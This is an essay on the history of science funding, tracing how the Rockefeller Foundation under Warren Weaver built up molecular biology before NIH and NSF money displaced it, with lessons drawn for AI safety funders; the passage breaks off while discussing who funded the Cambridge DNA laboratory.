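# Research fields that philanthropy started and governments took over, and what they suggest for AI safety

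## What it means for government to take over a field

Several fields of science started on private money and now run mostly on public money. Molecular biology is the best-known example. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the early work in the 1930s, and the United States government became the main funder after the Second World War. Foundations also paid first for wheat and rice breeding for poor countries and for parts of aeronautics and computer science, and governments later paid far more. AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, also got much of its early money from philanthropists, so its funders have a practical reason to learn how these earlier changes happened.

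From here on, "handoff" means a change in which government becomes the main funder of a field that a private foundation funded first. The foundation and the government don't have to agree to it. It counts whether the foundation planned for years to pass the field on or discovered that a government agency was spending ten times as much and that its own grants hardly mattered any more. A field that government funded from the beginning doesn't count, and neither does one where public money has begun to arrive but the foundation still pays most of the costs.

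This definition covers only who pays the yearly cost of salaries, equipment and students. Three other things can pass from a foundation to a government: the researchers the foundation trained and the laboratories, departments and journals it helped to start; the research agenda, meaning the questions that the funder and the scientists think worth answering; and the method of deciding who gets grants and on what terms.

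Funding methods differ in what a grant pays for and who chooses it. An institutional grant gives a university money for its buildings or endowment, which the university allocates itself. A project grant pays for one planned piece of research by named investigators over a fixed number of years. Some funders rely on a programme officer, an employee who finds, judges and proposes grants. Others rely on peer review, in which other scientists select the proposals.

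A government can adopt a foundation's methods of giving grants well before it takes over the funding. Kohler describes how this happened in the United States in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*, a history of the Rockefeller Foundation in the 1920s. In 1916 the foundation's leaders turned down a modest request for $50,000 to spend on individual research grants. For the next decade the various Rockefeller boards mostly gave universities endowment, buildings and general support, and let eminent scientists decide what to research. When the boards merged in 1928, the new policy favoured research over teaching, individuals over institutions, and agreed schemes of work over open-ended support. Warren Weaver, the foundation's head of natural sciences, made his project grants in biology under this policy in the 1930s. In 1945 the geographer Isaiah Bowman drew up the first plan for a national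 science foundation, which Kohler calls "a virtual replica" of the Rockefeller one. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, ignored most of Bowman's plan when he wrote his own, but he too wanted the new agency to make grants, as Rockefeller did, although his wartime office had used contracts. Congress did not create the agency until 1950.

Government can also take over a field's funding without taking over its research agenda. Suppose a foundation spends $3 million a year on six university groups that study how soil fungi feed the roots of forest trees. After ten years, an agriculture ministry realises that the groups know a lot about a fungus that kills wheat, and offers them $30 million a year to work on it. They accept, and use the money to hire more people, move into larger laboratories and train more students. Government now pays about nine-tenths of the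 costs. But nobody at the ministry cares how fungi feed trees, so that work ends when the foundation stops paying. This is a handoff by the definition above, though it comes close to defeating the foundation's original purpose.

One could object that the wheat work is a different field, in which case there was no handoff. The same problem arises in real cases, because a field's content tends to change when its funder does. Whether it is still the same field afterwards depends partly on how broadly one defines it.

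### Who paid for university science before 1945

In the nineteenth century, American scientists lacked the state patronage that their European colleagues had. The government paid for work of immediate use, such as coastal and geological surveys. For more fundamental research, scientists went to merchants and manufacturers, as Murray (2012) recounts in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*. When comets appeared over Boston in 1843, Harvard's supporters used the excitement to raise money for a telescope. When Harvard wanted to hire the geologist Louis Agassiz, the industrialist Abbott Lawrence guaranteed his salary. In the 1880s Edward Pickering, director of the Harvard Observatory, tried to raise an endowment whose income would support research every year, but at first he had little success because donors preferred to build observatories.

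The large foundations made this patronage steadier. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, which had an endowment of $22 million, chose areas where government spent little or nothing, such as geophysics and embryology. By 1925 at least a dozen large foundations were supporting academic research on a large scale. Between 1918 and 1925 the General Education Board, one of the Rockefeller boards, put $20 million into astronomy, physics, chemistry and biology.

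Government and industry spent more on research than the foundations did, but mostly in their own laboratories. According to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from a science policy centre at Arizona State University, federal research was strong in agriculture, technical standards and geology. The Department of Agriculture had the largest life-science programme, and health research had nothing comparable. The Hygienic Laboratory, the forerunner of the National Institutes of Health, received $50,000 in 1904. CSPO compares this with more than $1 million that it says the Rockefeller Foundation spent on medical research in 1902. Kohler dates the foundation to 1913, so either the year or the donor is wrong, and the comparison gives only a hint of the relative scale. Drug companies built up substantial research from the 1930s, but they also spent most of the money in-house.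 That left Carnegie and Rockefeller as the main supporters of academic research in most fields.

The philanthropic boards were the main patrons of university research, but not of universities as a whole. By the mid-1920s eight private universities had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million each, and the University of California's yearly state appropriation equalled the income on an endowment of about $180 million. Raymond Fosdick, a Rockefeller adviser, wrote in 1927 that the boards' money was "relatively insignificant" against such sums. In 1926 his colleague Trevor Arnett had suggested that philanthropy should support the advancement of knowledge, since students and the state could be counted on to pay for teaching.

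I think this matters a good deal for the later cases.

Foundations could steer university research with modest budgets because almost nobody else was paying for it, an advantage that a foundation entering a crowded field today does not have. The funding was also small and haphazard. L. C. Dunn, a zoologist at Columbia, complained in 1945 that American support for science "has not been the result of decision but of chance".

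### Who pays now

Three federal agencies recur in the cases below. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the successor to the Hygienic Laboratory, is the main public funder of biomedical research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a government agency despite its name, created by Congress in 1950 to support fundamental research. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID), founded in 1961, distributed American foreign aid, including money for crop research.

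The best recent figures for universities come from a yearly survey by NCSES, the NSF's statistical office, reported in *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). American universities spent $117.7 billion on research in fiscal 2024, and the federal government paid for $64.7 billion of it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, paid $35.5 billion of the federal total, and NSF paid $7.2 billion. Murray gives earlier figures for science and engineering at the 50 universities with the largest research budgets. The shares below are calculated from the dollar amounts in the two sources.

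| Source of money | Top 50 universities, 2009 | All universities, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 60% | 55% |
| Universities' own funds | 17% | 26% |
| Nonprofits and other sources | 10% | 9% (nonprofits alone, 6%) |
| Business | 7% | 5% |
| State and local government | 6% | 5% |

The columns cover different sets of universities and fields, so the gap between them does not show a trend. Across all universities, the federal share barely changed, from 56% in 2014 to 55% in 2024.

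Philanthropy's share depends on how much of the second row counts as philanthropy. Murray put it at almost 30% of research money in the leading universities by adding the universities' own funds to the "other" category, because those funds come largely from gifts and endowment income. The same sum for 2024 would give about 34%, which is surely too high. A more detailed NCSES table, *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*, breaks down the $30.2 billion that universities spent from their own funds in 2024. Of that, $7.1 billion is unrecovered indirect costs, meaning overheads such as buildings and power that outside grants did not fully cover. Another $1.9 billion is the universities' agreed share of the cost of outside projects. A university can meet both kinds of cost from any income it has. Direct grants from nonprofits come to 6%, which is too low because it leaves out research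 paid for by donors' endowments. The true share lies between the two, but the survey does not record where universities' own money came from.

Murray also found that 73% of gifts over $10 million to leading universities went to applied fields such as medicine and engineering, compared with 56% of federal money. Before the war, the government had funded applied research and private patrons had funded fundamental research, but by the 2000s these roles had roughly reversed.

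Public money can also shrink. *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers* (Nadworny, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had cancelled or paused more than $11 billion of federal research money for universities in two years. NIH made nearly 12% fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than in the year before Trump took office, according to an analysis covered in *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026). The 2024 survey predates these cuts. Spending may also lag behind them, because universities spend a grant over several years. At the University of Texas at Austin, for example, federally funded research rose from nearly $700 million to nearly $850 million in fiscal 2025 (*UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation*, UT News, 2026). But UT Austin is a poor guide to other universities because it leads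 the country in NSF-funded research.

### What case studies can and cannot show

Most of what anyone knows about handoffs comes from histories of single fields, and historians write about fields that became important. These histories alone can't show what makes a handoff more likely, because that requires a comparison with the forgotten fields. Suppose foundations tried to start 100 fields and governments took over ten, eight of which had an energetic programme officer with a scientific background. If 72 of the 90 forgotten fields also had such an officer, the proportion is 80% in both groups and the officer made no visible difference. Collections such as Luke Muehlhauser's case studies of early field growth can be only as representative as the histories they draw on.

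The 90 failed fields are hard to find because they leave little behind. The researchers move into other work, and no department survives to commission a history. Occasionally a failure is big enough to notice. One example is a radio telescope in California meant to search for signals from other civilisations. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Nathan Myhrvold, its former technology chief, gave over $30 million for it between 2002 and 2010. According to Murray, the project struggled from the start to win lasting government support. In 2008 California and the federal government both reduced their funding, and Allen gave more.

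Even a complete list of successes and failures would not show whether a field would have grown without the foundation, which is harder to determine. Good programme officers look for fields that are about to take off, so the fields they choose will flourish more often than others, and some would have flourished anyway on someone else's money. Each case therefore requires an estimate of what would probably have happened otherwise. The foundation's effect may have been partial. Without it, the field might have developed ten years later, in another country, or around different questions.

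Two of Murray's examples show that how much difference a donor made is a separate question from who ended up paying. Allen's money made a large difference, because without it there would very likely have been no telescope, and government never took the project over. In 2007 David Koch gave MIT $100 million for cancer research, half of it for a new building. MIT had had a cancer centre since 1969, and researchers at its successor held over 100 grants from NIH and other funders, so most of the biology would presumably have gone ahead without him. His gift changed how the research was organised by bringing biologists and engineers together in 40 laboratories in one building.

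Evidence about what would have happened without a foundation's money is seldom conclusive. The better evidence shows whether another funder was ready to support the same people, and whether the field grew at about the same time in places where the foundation spent nothing. Kohler's history offers a small test of this sort for research grants as a method. In the 1920s the Medical Research Council in Britain and the Notgemeinschaft, an emergency fund for German science, were also building up support for individual research. American agencies might well have come to use research grants in the same way if Rockefeller had never made any, though probably with less practice in running them.

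## How the Rockefeller Foundation built up molecular biology, 1932 to 1951

The Rockefeller boards spent about $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933. Almost all of it paid for buildings and endowment, mostly at a few large institutions. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, an article that the journal *Minerva* published in 1976, gives the detail. The International Education Board granted $16 million for the natural sciences from 1923 to 1929 and spent 1.6% of that directly on research. The General Education Board spent 1.1% of its $12.2 million for the natural sciences on research. Medical schools received another $28.1 million by 1932, and before 1929 only $60,000 of it went to research as such. (These three sums come to $56 million, so the $45 million presumably leaves out part of the money for medical schools.)

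The officers had a political reason for making only institutional grants. The foundation answered to no electorate, and its right to influence national institutions had been highly controversial before the First World War. Giving money to institutions made it harder to accuse the foundation of dictating to scientists. It similarly left the choice of fellows to committees of the National Research Council, a body of scientists. The officers also believed in making "the peaks higher", by which they meant that a few very strong universities would lead the rest to improve through competition.

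The policy became less effective partly because it had succeeded. Student numbers rose, alumni began giving to science departments, and industrial laboratories hired the graduates. Research costs rose faster than endowment income. By the mid-1920s, a foundation with a fixed endowment could no longer influence all of academic science through capital grants, though it could still influence a small part of it. The 1928 reorganisation put research ahead of teaching, which allowed the foundation to concentrate its money, but it did not specify which field to fund.

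### How the foundation settled on biology

For the next few years the officers mostly carried on as before. Two-thirds of the $11.9 million they spent on the natural sciences from 1929 to 1932 was capital investment. Grants to individual researchers came to $368,000 and went mainly to Europeans. Building grants also exposed the foundation to events it could not control. In 1930 it promised $655,000 to the Kaiser Wilhelm Gesellschaft, which ran many of Germany's leading research institutes, for the land, buildings and equipment of two new ones (Macrakis, *The Rockefeller Foundation and German Physics under National Socialism*). When the Nazis took power in 1933, the institute for cell physiology had been built but the institute for physics had not, and the foundation had to decide what to do about the rest of the money it had promised.

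The foundation went through several plans for the natural sciences before it chose biology. In the mid-1920s Edwin Embree, a Rockefeller officer, started a programme in "human biology" that included human genetics, brain research and racial biology, but it did not survive the reorganisation. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, became head of the natural sciences division in September 1930 and proposed to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. He resigned within a year. Max Mason, a mathematical physicist who was by then president of the foundation, replaced him with Warren Weaver, a former colleague from the University of Wisconsin. Weaver was trained in mathematics and classical physics and had thought quantum mechanics was a passing fashion. He arrived in New York in 1932 convinced that the future of the physical sciences lay in their application to biology, and Mason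 and the trustees welcomed the idea. If Spoehr had stayed, the money might have gone to forestry instead, and Kohler concludes that the choice of field was largely a matter of chance.

The idea was not new, since geneticists, embryologists and hormone researchers were already telling one another that physics and chemistry would transform their subjects. Weaver's advantage was that he had no training in any branch of biology, so he thought about problems to solve rather than departments to support. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the programme, he later argued that biology had lagged because living things have a middling number of variables, all interdependent. Physicists had succeeded with problems that had either a few variables or billions that theory could treat in bulk. Nobody can take out a human heart and study it alone, as a watchmaker can with a spring.

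Weaver's first detailed proposal, in the autumn of 1932, covered most of natural science. Its main sections were the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes", meaning whatever goes on in living things; the same three sciences applied to the earth and atmosphere; genetics; and quantitative psychology. Lesser sections dealt with the structure of matter, physical and colloid chemistry, and statistics. Mason struck out psychology and all the lesser sections. He kept earth science but made clear that he thought it marginal, and the trustees ended it in 1934 after a few small grants. That left vital processes, including genetics, and a project would not qualify merely because it was interesting.

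The cuts removed the fields Weaver knew best and left him with fields that overlapped with those of Alan Gregg, the head of medical sciences, who was building a programme in psychiatry and brain research. At first the two men worked as one unit. In December 1933 they presented their fields to the trustees together, from neurophysiology and hormones to vitamins and cell physiology, under the name "psychobiology". Gregg took the work that was ready for psychiatry or medicine, and Weaver took the sciences that needed more basic research first. Kohler thinks this arrangement was probably critical. In the worst years of the Depression some people blamed physics and chemistry for unemployment and even proposed a moratorium on research. The trustees would hardly have paid for physical science for its own sake, but they would pay for it as groundwork for treating mental illness.

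### The review of 1934

At the meeting where they approved this programme, the trustees appointed a committee to reconsider the foundation's policies. The foundation was short of money. Its securities had yielded 6.59% of their book value in 1929 but 4.21% in 1933, the crash had made it foolish to sell them, and the cost of winding up programmes from the 1920s was about to peak. One trustee, Ernest Hopkins, doubted that civilisation would last long enough to benefit from research and wanted to spend much of the available money on a study of crime.

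Raymond Fosdick, who had designed the 1928 reorganisation, chaired the committee. He asked a panel of scientists for their opinion of Weaver's programme and made Simon Flexner the panel's chairman, perhaps because he knew Flexner disliked the programme. Flexner directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, a separate body with its own laboratories, where each department head worked on whatever he thought important.

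Flexner argued that such a plan would shut out some areas of research and draw scientists into others for the sake of the grants. He didn't think it amounted to a programme, since the methods of physics and chemistry were general tools that any biologist might use. He found "something anomalous" in mathematicians and physicists having so much influence over biology and medicine. He also thought the officers had chosen some projects because they fitted the scheme, with little regard for whether they were feasible. Henry Dakin, who ran a private biochemical laboratory, asked for less planning and "more scientific opportunism". William Howell, a retired physiologist, also feared for the independence of science, but would have accepted long-range goals if the foundation had endowed a few strong universities to pursue them.

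Fosdick wrote that he had got "very little" from the panel. He saw its complaint as an old quarrel that the foundation had settled in 1928. He also wrote the committee's report himself, so the review was hardly a neutral test of planned science.

Still, he shared some of Flexner's doubts. In March 1934 he had invited Weaver to his home and warned him about overselling the programme to the trustees. He now asked David Edsall for advice. Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard Medical School, had always supported Weaver, but he saw no dependable evidence that large spending would bring quick results. He expected knowledge to accumulate slowly and to matter a great deal "in the course of a few decades", and he advised the foundation to choose its projects more strictly. His forecast was a good one, as Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

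Fosdick followed Edsall. His report, in December 1934, reminded the officers that money gave them "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour" and asked them to use it carefully. The trustees then abolished the grants that universities could spend on any research they liked and reduced the fellowships in fields outside the special programmes. Both cuts removed money that people other than the officers had been allocating. The trustees also asked Weaver to call his programme "experimental biology". The review increased the officers' influence over research, which Flexner had complained was already too great.

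### How a project grant worked

Weaver had hoped to give money mainly to universities, whose own committees would distribute it, and to add fellowships and small grants of $100 to $1,000 to individuals. The crisis of 1933 and 1934 made the foundation suspend the institutional grants and most of the small ones. Weaver came to depend instead on project grants, which had begun as a provisional compromise between institutional and small grants. They paid about $6,700 a year, usually for three years.

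Before making such a grant, Weaver or his staff had to find the right people, which meant keeping up contacts in eight disciplines and learning whose opinion to trust. They drew on acquaintances that the Rockefeller boards had made in the 1920s. In the early years Weaver relied on committees of the National Research Council, but as he grew more confident he looked for applicants himself.

He then asked whether the work fitted the programme, which usually meant that it applied a technique from physics or chemistry to a biological problem. Often one scientist had the technique and another had the problem, so the officers paid for the two to work together. The officers could also discreetly influence the plan while discussing it with the applicants. The trustees then approved the money. Most of them knew law or business and could not tell whether the proposals were the best available, which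 remained a source of tension until Fosdick became president in 1936 and encouraged more explanation. The university supplied the laboratory and paid the overheads.

The trustees liked these grants because they were large enough to avoid complaints that the foundation was scattering its money, and small enough not to look extravagant during the Depression. They also liked joint projects because they suspected that academic departments kept scientists from working on the same problem.

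By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition, and six in genetics. All but eight were in the United States. At the usual grant size, the 39 projects would have cost about $260,000 a year. The money the foundation promised for two German institutes in 1930 would have paid for about 33 such grants for three years.

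A grant to Columbia University in 1934 shows how the method could work. Harold Urey, a Columbia chemist, had discovered heavy hydrogen, or deuterium, three years earlier. Its atoms weigh about twice as much as those of ordinary hydrogen but react in nearly the same way. A biochemist can therefore build deuterium into a food molecule, feed it to an animal and find out where the atoms went. Before such tracers existed, biochemists could mostly measure only what an animal ate and excreted. Columbia's biologists and biochemists had questions about metabolism that Urey's isotope could help answer, so the foundation paid for them to work with him. Rudolf Schoenheimer, a refugee from Germany, developed the tracer technique in Hans Clarke's biochemistry department. He and his colleagues found that fat from recent meals soon turned up in the body's fat stores, which meant that the body was constantly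 renewing a reserve that many had thought inert. Kohler counts the isotope work among the programme's particular successes.

The foundation also paid Theodor Svedberg, at Uppsala in Sweden, to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. It spins a solution so fast that the proteins sink, and their speed gives an estimate of their size. The foundation then paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in America. Instruments were a fairly safe choice for a funder that had to show results, because a new technique applied to an old problem was almost certain to turn up something.

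Few of the people funded under the heading of biochemistry were conventional academic biochemists, and the discipline's older leaders got almost nothing. Weaver thought that outsiders were doing the most promising work, so he funded physical and organic chemists, physicists, physiologists and mathematicians. According to Kohler, a new generation of biochemists who could work with isotopes and the ultracentrifuge had emerged by the late 1930s, and many of them had come through the Rockefeller programme.

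### Which fields to back

Weaver judged a field partly by its scientific promise and partly by what a grant of this size could do for it. He wanted fields that had already had some success and had obvious room for more. A field could be so poor that the foundation would have to spend heavily before anyone saw a result, or already rich enough that another grant would make little difference.

Biochemistry suited Weaver best. It had departments, trained recruits, clear problems, and large areas where nobody had yet used the new physical techniques. Cell physiology and genetics were good prospects for similar reasons. Nutrition was a big and growing field of obvious public importance, but government agencies and drug companies were already paying for it, so he supported only the biochemistry of vitamins. He thought embryology was small and healthy and was content to leave it small.

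Biophysics was the hardest field to build up, even though the programme aimed to bring physics into biology. Weaver wrote in 1938 that it was "still for the most part an orphan subject", and that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they could see little chance of a permanent job. Changing that would have meant endowing chairs, building laboratories and training people for years, which the foundation was unwilling to do. Weaver instead recommended the subject to a newly created foundation, as one for donors with faith and patience. The historian Lily Kay, in her survey of the life sciences *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, dates the arrival of biophysics as a proper discipline to well into the 1950s.

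The most admired example of a foundation starting a new field therefore rested on a rule that steered money away from subjects without jobs. Weaver's grants changed what people did in disciplines that could already employ them. Kay notes that biochemistry had abundant resources by the 1920s. A funder who makes project grants in a field without departments copies only part of Weaver's method, because he could count on universities to pay the professors.

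In a progress report of May 1936, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the foundation's money had added to the amount of research "without changing, in any significant way, the nature or quality of such research". He claimed a deeper influence on a handful of projects, including Linus Pauling's at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), William Astbury's X-ray studies of large molecules, and work by Niels Bohr, August Krogh and George de Hevesy with radioactive isotopes. Even there, he said, the success was so far more potential than actual.

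Weaver's admission of failures is more credible than his claim of successes, because he was reporting on his own programme and had good reason to find some successes but none to exaggerate its failures. Flexner had objected that grants would pull scientists away from the work they wanted to do, but Weaver complained that many of them had taken the money and carried on much as before.

The programme grew once the economy recovered. In 1937 Fosdick moved hormones, nutrition and the biology of sex to Gregg's division. Weaver asked for organic and physical chemistry in exchange, because he thought America was badly short of chemists who could work out the structure of natural substances. The foundation resumed making some large grants, with Caltech, Copenhagen and Uppsala among the main recipients. A second expert panel warmly approved the programme in 1938, and in that year's annual report Weaver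 called the field "molecular biology". The programme ran until 1951, when Weaver drew up the plan for leaving it.

### The "manager of science"

Eric Gilliam calls Weaver the greatest scientific grant funder of all time in *turning risk appetite into impact*, a 2026 FreakTakes essay on how the nonprofit behind OpenAI should spend its money.

Kohler makes a more limited claim. He thinks Weaver created a new job, which he calls "a manager of science". Research directors at companies such as General Electric and Kodak managed scientists in their own laboratories. Weaver had no laboratory and didn't supervise anyone's experiments. He followed a large area of chemistry and biology in several countries, set priorities, looked for weak points and found people to work on them. Walter Fletcher was doing something similar at the Medical Research Council in Britain.

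Weaver's work depended on arrangements made by others. Fosdick defended him against the trustees for years. The foundation's divisions matched the broad areas of academic knowledge, so each head could shape a programme without being tied to one practical question. Others had tried something similar with public money and failed. The astronomer George Ellery Hale wanted the National Research Council to pass government funds on to individual scientists, but he opposed requiring the scientists to account for the money, and the government preferred its own bureaux.

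The heads of the later public agencies had similar opportunities in theory, but peer review and the size of their budgets left them much less discretion. Kohler concludes that government support for science has tended either to serve practical ends or to be "unilluminated by a keen and discriminating vision". He doesn't try to show this. His evidence comes almost entirely from the Rockefeller archives, where Weaver's choices are easy to follow, and he doesn't compare them with a sample of grants from a public agency. He does show that one officer looking after 39 projects could learn enough about several sciences to choose sensibly among them, but that is little evidence of how an officer would choose among thousands of projects.

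### Social control and "superior men"

The foundation's leaders said openly that they wanted to understand people in order to control them. Mason described a joint programme for the natural, medical and social sciences "with the aim of control through understanding" (reprinted from Kay's work in CounterPunch's *the meaning of life*, 2017). In February 1934 Weaver gave the trustees a list of questions that a new "science of Man" might answer. He asked whether genetics could become so thorough that "we can hope to breed, in the future, superior men". He also wanted to know enough about the biology of sex to bring it under rational control, and enough about the body's workings "to rationalize human behavior".

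Kay made this language central to her 1993 book *The Molecular Vision of Life*. She argued that the Rockefeller programme aimed from the start to reshape living things and society, and that eugenic goals played a significant part in its design. In her view, Caltech benefited so much from the programme because its scientists and the foundation's officers shared a view of society as well as of science. She also thought the emphasis on molecules had drawn support away from problems such as growth, adaptation and the origin of species.

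The angriest response came from the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who had chaired Caltech's biology division and reviewed the book in the institute's magazine, Engineering & Science. He praised its scholarship but rejected its thesis. He had known Pauling and several of the others, and he found the idea that anyone had co-opted their research by guile "close to ludicrous". He granted that the trustees probably had their own virtues in mind when they spoke of human betterment, but he thought this a fairly benign ambition. He added that biologists were now making fast progress on the neglected problems with molecular methods.

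Kay (1993), in *Letters*, denied having said most of this. She wrote that the foundation's interest in social control was no secret, since its officers had put it in their documents. She also wrote that nobody had manipulated the Caltech scientists, who used the foundation as much as it used them and often told its officers how to plan. She called the result a "coproduction" by patrons and researchers from the same background. Sinsheimer replied in Engineering & Science's *Letters* that scientists do not think that way. He argued that molecular biology came when it did because X-ray diffraction, isotopes, electron microscopes and ultracentrifuges had made it possible. Sinsheimer and Horowitz (1993), in *Biology at Caltech*, also answered the historian Robert Olby, quoting his review, which had set Caltech's rise against a background of eugenic "cleansing" on the west coast. Kay (2001), *Biopower*,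 still described Weaver's programme as one that meant to apply the life sciences to social control.

The grants are better evidence of Weaver's motives than either side's account of them. If the hope of breeding better people had guided his choices, mammalian genetics should have been near the top of his list. But by the end of 1934 he had only six genetics projects of any kind, and in 1936 he listed mammalian genetics as a long-range opportunity that would need a good deal of money. He was rather relieved to give up hormones and the biology of sex in 1937, although he had offered the trustees the prospect of rational control over both. He also talked less about usefulness as the Depression eased. Kohler, writing 17 years before Kay's book, noted that the trustees were pressing strongly for relevance when Weaver made his speech. Weaver may have meant what he said, but he also needed the trustees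 to fund his program.

Kay may still be right more broadly that people who wanted to control living things would naturally favour a biology of parts that one can take out and alter. Many biologists favoured that kind of biology before Weaver had any money to give them, which is evidence against the foundation being its source. But they may have done so for the reasons Kay describes, and a foundation that shared those reasons would have helped them to win. To test this, one would have to see whether biologists turned to molecules as early in a country whose patrons had no ambition to control living things. Neither Kay nor Sinsheimer tried that comparison in their exchange.

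## How public money took over biology, 1940 to 1965, and how much credit the foundation deserves

Weaver had run his biology programme for eight years when he turned to war work in 1940. That year Vannevar Bush set up the National Defense Research Committee to help the armed forces with scientific problems, and Weaver offered to work for it full time. He planned to resign from the Rockefeller Foundation but kept his post and some of his duties. From July 1940 he ran the committee's section on aiming guns. According to *Warren Weaver*, a memoir by Rees (1987) for the National Academy of Sciences, he had few chances to act for the foundation after that.

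### From wartime contracts to research grants

Under the wartime contract for the section's biggest project, the government named the result it wanted, supervised the work and received a product, whereas Weaver's Rockefeller grantees had only to produce knowledge. The Army needed to hit fast, high-flying aircraft, and the gears and cams that calculated where to aim were too slow. Bell Telephone Laboratories offered to develop an electrical device to replace them, although nobody had yet proved any of its main parts. On Weaver's advice, the Army asked the committee in November 1940 to take charge of the work. The Army accepted the finished instrument in February 1942.

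Medical research joined this system in 1941, when Bush's organisation grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development and gained a Committee on Medical Research. The committee spent about $25 million by the end of the war, mostly through contracts with universities and hospitals. In 1932, Weaver's division had an annual budget of about $2 million for all the natural sciences.

Penicillin moved from foundation to government money within a few months. In the spring of 1941 Howard Florey of Oxford visited Weaver in London. Florey had a mould that produced a promising drug, but British industry was too busy with the war to grow enough of it for human tests. Weaver arranged the money for Florey to go to America and look for companies that could. The American government and the drug firms then paid for the development, which cost far more than the foundation would have considered spending.

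This public funding might have ended with the war, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been allowed to make grants for cancer research since 1937, and a 1944 law extended that power to health research in general. In 1946 the NIH took over several dozen unfinished wartime medical contracts and turned them into grants. It also set up panels of outside scientists, called study sections, to judge new proposals.

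Bush's science foundation took longer to create. Congress passed a bill in 1947, but President Truman vetoed it because it didn't let him choose the agency's director. He signed a revised version in May 1950. The law limited the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) to $15 million a year, a cap Congress removed in 1953. By then NIH already dominated the funding of academic biology, which is one reason American biologists have depended so much on a health agency.

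Rees puts the total for Weaver's biology grants from 1932 to 1959 at about $90 million, an average of about $3.3 million a year. The table compares that average with what Congress gave the two agencies, in rounded figures.

| Fiscal year | NIH, whole budget | NSF, whole budget | NIH budget as a multiple of $3.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | $8 million | not yet founded | 2 |
| 1950 | $50 million | founded that May | 15 |
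| 1955 | $81 million | $12 million | 25 |
| 1960 | $400 million | $150 million | 120 |
| 1965 | $1 billion | $420 million | 300 |

The comparison is rough because NIH's budget included its own laboratories and a great deal of clinical research, and NSF also paid for physics, astronomy and science teaching. Prices also roughly doubled between 1932 and 1959, so the average understates what the foundation spent in its later years. NIH's grants to outside researchers are a closer comparison. By NIH's own account, they came to just over $4 million in 1947 and more than $100 million in 1957. On that measure, NIH had overtaken the foundation in the biomedical sciences as a whole by about 1947. In the narrower field that Weaver called molecular biology, it probably did so a few years later, because many of the early grants went to medical problems.

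### Weaver leaves the field

In 1949 Weaver was still writing about the "century of biology" and promising that the new methods would lead to solutions for cancer, polio and the food supply. Two years later he presented a plan to move the foundation's money elsewhere. CSPO says federal money had displaced the foundation against his "advice and fervent desire". The Rockefeller Archive Center says he designed the exit himself and urged the foundation to turn to agriculture. Both accounts may be right, since he could have regretted the change and still seen that his grants no longer made much difference.

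This was also consistent with Weaver's own rules. He had kept out of most nutrition research in the 1930s because government and industry were already paying for it. Dean Rusk, the foundation's president, wrote in its 1958 report that it had originally chosen the life sciences partly because they lacked the support they deserved. By 1951 they no longer lacked it. Agriculture gave Weaver some continuity, because plant breeding could draw on the biology he had been funding and the foundation ran its farm programme from his division.

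The foundation decided on its exit in 1951 but carried it out gradually over several years. Rees's total includes grants up to Weaver's retirement in 1959, and Rusk wrote as late as 1958 that the life sciences still characterised the foundation's science programme. The foundation also funded a biophysics group at Utrecht and Delft from the mid-1930s until 1957.

Weaver drew up his exit plan when NIH's budget was already about 15 times his own average spending, so it was hardly a decision made in advance. He hadn't needed to persuade any agency to take over his grantees, because the war and Congress had produced the money without him. A foundation that wanted to copy him would need similar circumstances.

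In December 1955, in his retiring address as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he observed that support for science was moving "more and more to state sources". He worried that scientists might lose the freedom and support they needed if the public did not understand science, and he spent much of his later career explaining it to them.

### What passed to the government

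The public agencies adopted the project grant, which Kohler credits the large foundations with developing, almost unchanged, but they did not keep the officer's freedom to choose. In its 1933 statement of principles, the foundation said that fields of interest should play "the dominant role" in selection, and that officers would pick leading people and institutions within those fields. It also set aside a little money for unforeseen opportunities. An officer with those powers could hear about Florey's mould and pay for his journey. At NIH, scientists mostly proposed their own projects and panels of specialists ranked them. Scale alone would have made Weaver's method hard to keep. He had made a reputation by choosing 39 projects, while NIH's grant money for 1957 would have paid for about 15,000 at the $6,700 a year of a typical 1930s grant.

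Under peer review, biologists judged other biologists, which met Simon Flexner's complaint of 1934. But Weaver had favoured outsiders, and the established leaders of a field tend to sit on its review panels. A physicist with no record in biology would presumably have had a harder time with a panel of biochemists than with Weaver. However, a scientist whom Weaver turned down in 1935 had few other funders to try. By the late 1950s an applicant could go to NIH, NSF, the armed services or one of the disease charities, so a single bad judgement did less damage.

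Public agencies also neglected some subjects. When the Rockefeller Foundation returned to molecular biology in 1984, it started a programme on rice. Rice was the staple food of a large part of the world, yet nobody had mapped its DNA or shown that scientists could insert new genes into it. Thirty years of generous public funding for molecular biology had left the crop almost untouched because the governments that paid most of the money mainly wanted to cure diseases. By the time the programme ended in 2000, some 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part.

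### Who paid for Cambridge, and for the European institutes

Accounts differ about who first paid for the Cambridge laboratory where James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. CSPO names the Rockefeller Foundation as the main initial funder and says the government's Medical Research Council (MRC) later paid part of the costs. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, says Rockefeller grants paid for many of the laboratory's assistants and for the X-ray equipment that was "central to the mapping of DNA".

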